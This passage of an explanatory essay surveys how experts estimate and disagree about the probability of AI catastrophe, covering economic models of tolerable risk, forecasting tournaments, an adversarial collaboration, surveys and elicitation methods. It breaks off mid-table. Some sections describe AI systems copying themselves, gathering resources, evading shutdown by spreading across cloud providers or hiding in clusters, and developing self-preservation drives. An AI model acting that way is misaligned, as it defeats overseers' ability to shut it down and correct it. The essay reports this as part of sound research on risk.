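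The philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, objects that such arguments exaggerate the stakes because they ignore the dangers of later centuries. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about 1,000 years rather than a billion, and avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of about ten years rather than ten million.

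The objection is strongest against people who think the risk is high. Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives and R the risk of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then:

v × (1 − R) ÷ R

Eliminating this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged would raise the expected value to v ÷ R. That is an increase of exactly v, the value of one century, whatever R is. A pessimist who expects high risk in every century would therefore gain no more from making this century safe than an optimist would.

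Defenders of Bostrom's 2003 argument can reply that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two, it may colonise other planets, or a well-behaved superintelligence may protect it, and the risk may then stay close to zero. Thorstad has questioned whether there is good evidence for such a large and lasting fall in risk. The stake enters the calculation as a utility, but its size depends on another probability that nobody can check. If Thorstad is right, extinction would still be an enormous loss, because one century contains billions of lives, but it would no longer outweigh every other consideration.

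### Growth against survival

In his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones studies how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. In his model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. The planner's best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number often written θ, here called the curvature. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With a curvature above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

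In a simplified version of the problem, an AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction. When the planner stops the AI, consumption stays where it is and the risk ends. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as a 10% rise in consumption outweighs a 1% chance of losing everything, which holds while a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. If a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, the planner would keep the AI running at first.

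| Curvature | Years before stopping | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

All three planners agree on the danger and the growth, but a planner with a utility curvature of 2 or 3 stops much sooner because, as people get richer, an extra dollar quickly becomes worth less compared with an extra year of life.

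Jones also considers an AI that reduces ordinary mortality and, according to Bostrom's summary, finds that this greatly increases the tolerable risk. This is because longer life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80 and left their consumption unchanged, a person who valued every year equally would accept a risk of up to 50%, whatever the curvature of their utility function.

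Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach much more cautious conclusions. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they assume that explosive growth requires it to take over the main decisions in the economy. They combine four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that an AI whose goals were good at first can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is:

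P(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

The paper's values for the four steps were chosen to roughly match well-known public estimates of P(doom), but they are illustrations, not the views of the people who gave those estimates. The last column is calculated from the four probabilities.

| Scenario | Arrives | Takes over | Bad goals from the start | Goals go wrong later | P(doom) | Takeover goes well |
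|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ASI Possible | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% | 15% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

"Radically Agnostic" and "Grok Will Know Better" have similar values of P(doom), but the chance of a takeover that goes well is about ten times higher in the second. A single P(doom) does not show this difference, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to go ahead.

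Growiec and Prettner compare two futures to find the tolerable risk. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With a takeover, there is some probability that everyone dies immediately, and otherwise consumption grows by up to 40% a year. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column repeats the calculation for a population that starts at 50 times subsistence consumption.

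| Curvature | Growiec and Prettner's threshold | Threshold starting at 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

They prefer a curvature of 1.5, which fits most of the estimates they cite of how individuals behave. If two officials both put the risk of immediate extinction at 10%, the one with a curvature of 1 should build the AI and the one with a curvature of 1.5 should refuse. With a curvature of 1 and growth of 30%, the planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover. With a curvature of 1.5, the gap would have to be at least 196 years.

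The two scenarios with similar values of P(doom) also lead to opposite decisions. With a curvature of 1, the planner would accept a takeover under the "Grok Will Know Better" probabilities but reject one under "Radically Agnostic", because a 50% chance of bad goals from the start is already above the 45% threshold.

The last column shows that the lowest thresholds depend on a questionable starting point. Growiec and Prettner define one unit of consumption as the minimum people need to survive, and their published figures fit a starting level of about 47,000 units. That is a plausible yearly income in dollars, but nobody consumes 47,000 times what they need to survive. With a curvature of 1.5, people at that level already have 99.5% of the maximum possible utility, so even explosive growth can add almost nothing to it. Starting at 50 times subsistence raises the threshold about thirtyfold.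 The threshold is still much lower than with a curvature of 1, so the general pattern holds, but 0.28% shouldn't be treated as a measured limit.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates of what society should pay for safety are less sensitive to the starting level of consumption. With a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Starting at 50 times subsistence lowers that only to about 75%. Growiec and Prettner infer that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The direction seems right, but these figures are for removing the risk completely and don't show how much safety an extra billion dollars would buy.

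With their preferred curvature of utility, Growiec and Prettner reach a much lower threshold for acceptable risk than Bostrom, mainly because they count different benefits. In Bostrom's gamble, people alive today could gain far longer lives, while in Growiec and Prettner's, humanity could gain more consumption, which soon adds little value. They acknowledge that an AI that reduced other dangers would make the gamble more attractive, but reply that it might also increase them, and that natural extinction risks are tiny compared with the risk from AI. This reply covers threats to humanity's survival but not deaths from ageing, which matter enormously on a person-affecting view and much less to a planner who sees each generation replacing the last.

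Growiec and Prettner also doubt that a benevolent planner will make the choice. A few political leaders and company heads will probably decide, and they may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that their rivals leave them no choice. Humanity could then act as if its utility curvature were below 1, even if most people's curvature is well above 1.

### What a government may do with such numbers

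Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against using these probabilities in policy on a view of what makes government legitimate. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The need for justification is greater when a policy imposes large, uneven burdens. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would require some companies and users to make a sacrifice because of a speculative danger.

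The thresholds above strengthen their argument in one respect, because people who agreed that the risk was 10% could still reasonably disagree about the curvature of utility, the discount rate and the importance of future generations. A government that restricted AI because its own calculation gave a threshold of 0.28% would be imposing contested values as well as a contested probability.

But if a company's AI could kill everyone, allowing its development also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they have as strong a claim to a justification as the company does. Governments already recognise such claims when they make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The legitimacy argument therefore doesn't by itself favour leaving AI unregulated, though it does make a precise P(doom) a poor basis for coercive rules.

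The philosopher Huw Price puts the emphasis elsewhere in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024). He defends a familiar principle of risk management, that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, critics who dismiss AI risk because it is unlikely or unproven have missed the point, since they would also need to show that it is unlikely enough. The principle is closely related to the argument from inductive risk, and it follows from expected utility. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when it reduces the probability of that loss by more than:

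C ÷ L

If the loss is a million times the cost, a reduction of one in a million is enough.

High stakes lower the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, but they don't strengthen weak evidence or show that a given precaution would work. The formula depends on how much the precaution changes the risk, which can't be inferred from a 10% P(doom). Suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but has a 2% chance of driving the work into secret programmes that raise it by 60 points. On balance, the pause would then increase the expected risk by about 0.2 points. Because the pause could either lower or raise the risk of extinction, giving extinction more weight doesn't favour the pause.

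Applying Price's principle also requires deciding which loss is the big one. On the impersonal view it is extinction, and precautions are extremely easy to justify. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, a ban would also cause a huge loss, because everyone alive today would die of ordinary causes when they might have lived for centuries.

The principle works best for measures that are cheap and unlikely to backfire, such as testing powerful systems before release or reporting serious incidents. People with very different probabilities and utilities can support these. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence is much harder to justify to everyone. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects superintelligence to add just 20 years to their lives, would oppose it even if they thought the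 risk of extinction was 30%.

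## Why experts disagree

Many people who publish estimates of AI risk have read the same arguments and know one another's numbers, yet their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that people who reason perfectly from the same prior can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's estimates. The experts therefore don't meet at least one of his assumptions, and several studies have tried to find out which.

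### The agreement theorem

Aumann's theorem applies to two people who have the same prior for every claim and update it by Bayes' rule. They may learn different things and so reach different estimates of the chance of an event. But if their estimates become common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, even if neither person has revealed any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know both estimates, each knows the other knows them, and so on without end.

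Suppose two researchers both start with a 10% credence in an AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. One sees confidential test results that multiply her odds by six, which raises her credence to 40%. The other sees different confidential results that cut his odds to a third, which lowers his credence to about 4%. They then tell each other only their estimates. Each knows where the other started, so each can work out how strong the other's evidence must be. If the two sets of results are independent, both researchers now have odds of 1/9 × 6 × 1/3, or 2 to 9, which is about 18%.

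Real evidence usually overlaps, and then one exchange may not be enough. Each person revises, announces the new estimate, hears the other's and revises again. Perhaps this takes so long that busy people never finish. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with that guess and ended up refuting it. If two people want to come within a distance ε of each other, and accept a chance δ of failing, the number of messages they need is at most:

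a constant × 1 ÷ (δ × ε²)

For a distance of 10 percentage points and a 10% chance of failing, the formula gives 1,000 messages, multiplied by a constant. Cutting the distance to one point raises the 1,000 to 100,000. Each message can be as short as two bits. The formula doesn't include how much each person knows, so it gives the same number for two specialists with decades of reading as for two novices. Aaronson also showed that people with limited powers of calculation could imitate such a conversation, but the work grows so fast as the distance shrinks that he calls the method impractical.

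The theory also predicts how far people should move their estimates. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice hears this and answers 90%. If they share a prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, not just 10 or 15%, because her figure already takes his 5% into account. His actual estimate may be a little higher or lower, depending on what else he knows.

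Experts still disagree about AI after sharing their estimates. They may start from different priors, reason badly, or mean different things by the question. Evidence that only one side has can't sustain a disagreement by itself, because the other side could infer its strength from the estimates. It can if they don't trust each other's estimates, for example because each thinks the other is biased.

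Aaronson concludes that the common prior is the assumption to give up. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson have argued against this. If two people have different priors, something such as their friends or teachers made them different. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the difference is one of experience, and the theorem still applies. Someone who traces the difference back to genes should wonder how far to trust an opinion that other genes would have reversed.

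Aaronson replies that nothing in physics, biology or logic supplies a prior that everybody should share. When five-year-olds go to Sunday school, for example, their teachers are helping to set their priors about religion, not updating a shared one. Someone who discovers that their estimate of AI catastrophe depends on which group of people they happened to meet first therefore has a much weaker reason to move towards the other group on Aaronson's view than on Cowen and Hanson's.

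### Two attempts to settle it by argument

The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had from June to October 2022 to change one another's minds. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

At the end, the AI experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was still far above the superforecasters', at 3% versus 0.38%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The two groups differed by more percentage points on AI than on any other danger, and by the fewest on nuclear war.

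Measured as a ratio, the gap between experts and superforecasters is about as large for nuclear war as for AI. A reader of the announcement compared the medians for extinction through nuclear war, which were 0.55% for experts on that subject and 0.074% for superforecasters. The experts' median was about seven times as high, compared with about eight times for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Much of the gap over AI may therefore have little to do with AI itself. Experts on a danger seem to rate it several times higher than generalists do, and some people are more inclined than others to expect disaster of any kind.

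The tournament also made long arguments difficult. Participants later recalled that teammates could take more than a week to reply, so they forgot their own reasoning in the meantime, and that most teammates were anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant suspected that dividing people into teams by type had made them more stubborn. The two sides may therefore have disagreed because they never properly engaged with each other.

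A smaller study in April and May 2023 tested that possibility. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the question that divides them. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as "Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates". The 22 participants were 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects) and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

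The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, in writing and on video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined such a catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse so severe that for at least a million years the human population stays below one million or the world's yearly output stays below $1 trillion.

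| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
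| Severe harm from AI within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. By Aaronson's rule, a concerned participant who told a sceptic that their estimate was 25% should have expected the sceptic to arrive at about 25% on average, but the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The sceptics also had little to do with the fall in the concerned group's estimates. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

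Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the participants weren't engaged enough, weren't capable enough or didn't understand each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because participants each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and could summarise the other side's arguments well. The result is strongest for people like these, whom the organisers recruited because they disagreed sharply, so the study can't show how much argument would move someone with an estimate of 2% or 3% and no reputation for either view.

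### Near and distant expectations

Another explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, the disagreement should shrink as events unfold. The participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would substantially change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing body would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair with one person from each camp, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by about a twentieth, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

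The effect is small partly because the groups start so far apart. A sceptic at 0.1% whose odds rise tenfold is still at only 1%. The groups also differed in their best cruxes, which were mostly about research into making AI do what its developers intend for the concerned participants, and about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power for the sceptics. Evidence that would reassure one group would therefore often not change the other's view. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which people often discuss, weren't strong cruxes for either group.

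Both groups can accept a crux without realizing that they interpret it differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what avoiding shutdown would involve. An AI that rents computers from several cloud companies and starts new copies when one goes down might qualify. So might one that breaks into secure computing clusters and hides there, which is far harder. Two people picturing these different scenarios would give different probabilities for the same question.

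Both groups considered it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would be a sign of surprising new information, though people may also just follow their friends. If the first explanation is right, people do treat estimates as evidence, as Aumann described, but mainly estimates from people whose reasoning they already trust.

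Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, so the sceptics' low risk estimate doesn't rest on a belief that such AI is impossible. The groups differed on how long it would take AI to far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Some sceptics also thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people.

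The 30% and 40% in the last row of the table are close, but that question extended the period to a thousand years and widened the outcome to include average human well-being below 4 out of 10 and a halving of the population through misaligned AI. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, between two and three percentage points of it would fall before 2100, roughly twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe. The rest of the difference must come from the wider outcome or from an expectation that the danger will arrive late, and we can't tell from the two figures which matters more. Forecasts about the year 3000 may also be close because so little is known about it that people settle on middling numbers.

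Widening the outcome beyond extinction changes some people's estimates. The reader who asked about shutdown otherwise agreed with the concerned group but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. They also doubted the question about AI displacing humans, which didn't make clear whether people who rely on AI advisers that truly serve them would count as displaced. Some of the 405-year gap between the groups' dates may therefore come from different interpretations of the question.

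The remaining explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI, and the participants' reasoning supports it. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of more intelligent species, the reference class that gave Freitas-Groff his highest estimates. The two groups therefore had very different priors. They also disagreed about likelihood ratios, because the concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments helped much with forecasting and preferred to wait for demonstrations.

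People whose odds differed by a factor of two hundred did not always disagree about what to do. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The collaboration produced its explanations by questioning 22 people for two months. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses public statements to try to find out what divides people. It draws on 491 episodes, released between 2018 and 2026, of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and executives.

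Language models did the reading. They first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. They sorted the premises into five types:

- Factual premises describe the present or past, such as the claim that nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
- Forecasts describe the future, such as the claim that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
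- Causal premises connect a cause to an effect, such as the claim that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AIs.
- Evaluative premises judge something good or bad.
- Definitional premises fix what a term means.

The models also filled in unstated premises that the arguments needed. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person, 9,182 pairs in all. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models searched these pairs for contradictory claims, and marked a contradiction as a root if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others.

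One pair was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The models found seven contradictions between their views, three of which don't follow from any of the others. The two men disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could defeat rogue ones before the damage became permanent, and whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance. The other four contradictions, including one over whether making AI more capable also makes it more controllable, follow from the first of these.

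Raw counts of disagreements would be misleading, because people who state mostly facts have more opportunities to contradict each other about facts. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the contradictions with its share of the premises. The two shares would match if contradictions arose at random among the premises. The table gives both, averaged over the pairs. The definitional figures are the remainder after subtracting the other four types from the total.

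| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about what AI will do or about cause and effect. Factual premises are the most common kind, but they account for less than a fifth of the root disagreements. This fits the adversarial collaboration, where the two sides largely agreed about what AI could do in the near future but disagreed about what would follow.

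People often don't state their values, so a method that works from transcripts may mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their models recover unstated premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises in the whole collection were unstated. The method can also find conflicts over values when they exist. In arguments about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements were evaluative.

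This answers only part of the objection. A model that supplies an unstated value judgment will probably supply the same one for both speakers, such as that extinction is bad. LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but two people can agree on that and still differ greatly over how much medical progress they would give up to avoid a 1% chance of it. The method counts only contradictory claims and leaves out differences of emphasis, so it would tend to miss this kind of disagreement.

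Koçak and colleagues also point out that the adversarial collaboration found no moral conflict either, though unstated values had months to emerge. This is weak support, because participants estimated the probability of a tightly defined event and didn't have to agree on how bad it would be. In addition, none of the four explanations tested was about moral values.

The 11% for evaluative disagreements also mixes differences in values with other differences. It includes arguments about standards of evidence, such as Marc Andreessen's premise that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Someone may demand stronger proof before taking a danger seriously because of how they weigh false alarms against missed dangers, which is a difference in values, or because they distrust long chains of theory, which is not.

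Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, found no invented content and had no reservations about 196. They didn't check the later steps that produced the percentages, in which the models decided where two arguments clashed and what kind of clash it was. The guests of one podcast also aren't a representative sample of experts. The results are good evidence about how prominent people argue in public, but only indirect evidence about why they came to believe what they do.

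### Familiarity with the arguments

Sceptics might also disagree because they aren't familiar with the arguments for concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning.

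The answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated and that people can always switch off a badly behaved system. The other group saw AI as an agent that may escape control and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation.

The clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit neatly into either. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. The two views are consistent if someone thinks the risk is real but smaller than publicity suggests.

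Many respondents didn't know basic AI safety terms. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with almost any goal will seek things like resources and their own survival, because these help with most goals. People who knew the terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

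Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was a modest −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. They knew the terms and were much more worried than everyone else, so they may account for a good part of the correlation.

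In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, including a passage by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the effects of the four texts were too similar to tell apart. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds. In the adversarial collaboration, a stronger test, the sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours and learned to summarise the other side's case, but their estimates stayed near 0.1%.

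Unfamiliarity with the arguments may still lower the estimates of ordinary machine-learning researchers, even if it doesn't explain the views of the sceptics who have studied them most closely. Most machine-learning researchers have never spent 80 hours on the subject, and in the AI Impacts surveys, those who had thought about it a lot gave somewhat higher estimates than the rest.

### Who becomes an expert

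The opposite suspicion is that safety experts are worried because people who were already worried chose to become safety experts. Suppose 1,000 researchers consider the argument that AI could take over the world. If the argument is bad, 50 of them find it convincing, and if it is good, 500 do. The convinced researchers go into AI safety and the others return to their previous work. A survey of safety specialists would then find almost unanimous concern in either case. To tell the cases apart, we would need to know what share of everyone who considered the argument found it convincing, and nobody has recorded that.

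Several studies drew on people who may have reached their positions in this way. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration was recruited through recommendations from the same movement and its largest funder. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and he acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

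A commenter on the tournament suggested that joining was a stranger choice for experts than for superforecasters, who already entered forecasting contests in their spare time. The experts who joined and stayed might therefore be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The commenter also suspected that people who generally see the world as dangerous would rate every risk higher, which would fit the correlation across topics. Personality tests could have checked both ideas, but the commenter knew of none that had been run.

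Selection can't account for all the concern. In the much broader AI Impacts survey of 2023, even researchers who had thought little about the subject gave a median estimate of 5%.

Sceptics are also a selected group. Superforecasters qualify on questions that resolve within about two years, and on most such questions the safest forecast is that little will change. People who are good at this may carry the habit over to a technology that changes quickly, and the superforecasters in the tournament did underestimate AI progress. Another commenter noted that the Samotsvety forecasting team and the Metaculus community had done well in a recent forecasting contest and put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did, but cautioned that this was a tiny sample that could mislead in obvious ways.

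How people came to hold a view affects how much their agreement counts as evidence, though it doesn't show whether the view is true. If most of the concern among safety specialists comes from selection, a hundred worried specialists are much weaker evidence than a hundred people who reached the same view independently. The same is true of a hundred calm superforecasters who all learned to forecast on the same kind of question.

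### Disagreement that remained after feedback

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again, so they can learn from one another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used this method with 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three.

For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the following five years. Assuming that governments and companies added no new precautions, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at an average of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the concentration of power. With practical and cost-effective precautions, the first two fell to about 12% and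 the third to 11%. The study's threshold for "catastrophic" is far below extinction, so these figures aren't comparable with the tournament's.

When experts judged who is exposed to harm, they reached consensus on 81% of the cases in which the typical answer was "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those in which it was "moderately vulnerable". The researchers consider the remaining disagreement about exposure largely factual, so better data could reduce it, but they consider disagreement about who is responsible largely a matter of values. For example, whether a company that supplies computing power should answer for harm caused by other people's AI systems depends on how much blame a distant contributor deserves.

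Most experts' average severity scores were close to "substantial", the middle level, but their probabilities of catastrophe differed widely. Averages can hide such differences. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial" (level 3), while another puts 40 points on level 2, 40 on level 3 and 20 on "catastrophic" (level 5). Both average 3, but the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 20% chance.

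The experts' estimates varied less for risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime, than for misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power, which have no base rate. The experts had seen one another's figures and reasons twice. Aumann's theorem implies that such exchanges can lead people to agree if they share a prior, but these experts had no shared prior and no record to supply one.

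## Methods that make the judgements visible

The experts in the Delphi study differed most on risks that have no historical record. No procedure can supply that record, but some show which judgement produced each part of an estimate, so a reader can change one judgement and see how the result changes. Most of these procedures come from fields such as ecology, engineering and water planning, where people also have to make decisions before they have the data.

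### Asking experts in a structured way

Elicitation means asking people questions to get probabilities from them. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes it as a tool for critical decisions when data are missing or uninformative. The informal version is to phone a few specialists and average their answers. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) replaces this with fixed steps, which *Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) sets out for ecologists and conservationists.

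The organisers recruit a varied group of experts and write questions with numerical answers. Each expert investigates the question, clarifies what it means and privately gives an estimate. The organisers then show the experts how their estimates compare, and a facilitator leads a discussion of the differences. Finally, the experts estimate again and the organisers combine the second estimates. In *The IDEA protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming keeps both rounds anonymous, which makes it easier for experts to disagree with a senior colleague.

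Each question has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, the best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the first two. People who have to give a range for a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, usually make it too narrow. Under IDEA they choose the range and then say how much they trust it, and the organisers can stretch or shrink every range to a common level:

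adjusted low = best guess − (best guess − low) × (common confidence ÷ stated confidence)

The high end works the same way. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10%, with a range of 5 to 20% and 60% confidence. Rescaled to a common confidence level of 80%, the range becomes 3.3 to 23.3%. If the expert had given the same range with 100% confidence, it would become 6 to 18%.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the method on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the reef to eight groups, collected their answers remotely, and compared the answers with what happened. Organisers asking about AI catastrophe can follow every step except that comparison.

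IDEA can give every expert an equal say. In his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by their performance on test questions. These come from the same field as the main question, and the organiser knows the answers or soon will. For each test question, experts give a middle value, a low value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall below the low value about once, between the low and middle values about nine times, between the middle and high values about nine times, and above the high value about once.

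| Expert (invented results) | Below range | Lower half | Upper half | Above range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Badly overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray at least this far from the ideal pattern by chance. The organiser calculates 2N × Σ s ln(s ÷ p), where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers in each column and p is the ideal share, then looks up the result in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score that is higher for narrower ranges. The slightly overconfident expert's calibration score is almost 2,000 times the badly overconfident expert's, so the badly overconfident expert has practically no influence, whatever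 their reputation.

Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Volcanologists used it to advise on the eruption that began on Montserrat in 1995, and it suited them because they could write test questions about volcanoes. An organiser studying AI catastrophe could ask about benchmark scores or company revenue, but in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk. Weights based on such questions would therefore change the panel's P(doom) for reasons that may have nothing to do with catastrophe. The method can also give nearly all the weight to one or two people, so the final figure could mostly reflect their opinions.

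### Risk models with named parameters

Even a well-run panel may produce a total that nobody can take apart. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow a remedy from industries such as nuclear power. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, choose concrete scenarios and break each into parameters. They estimate the parameters for a world without AI from historical records, then choose an indicator of AI capability, so far a benchmark. Next, experts estimate how each parameter would change at different benchmark scores, and a simulation combines the answers. For the misuse of AI by attackers, the basic calculation is:

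expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

An invented example shows how the parts work together.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 |
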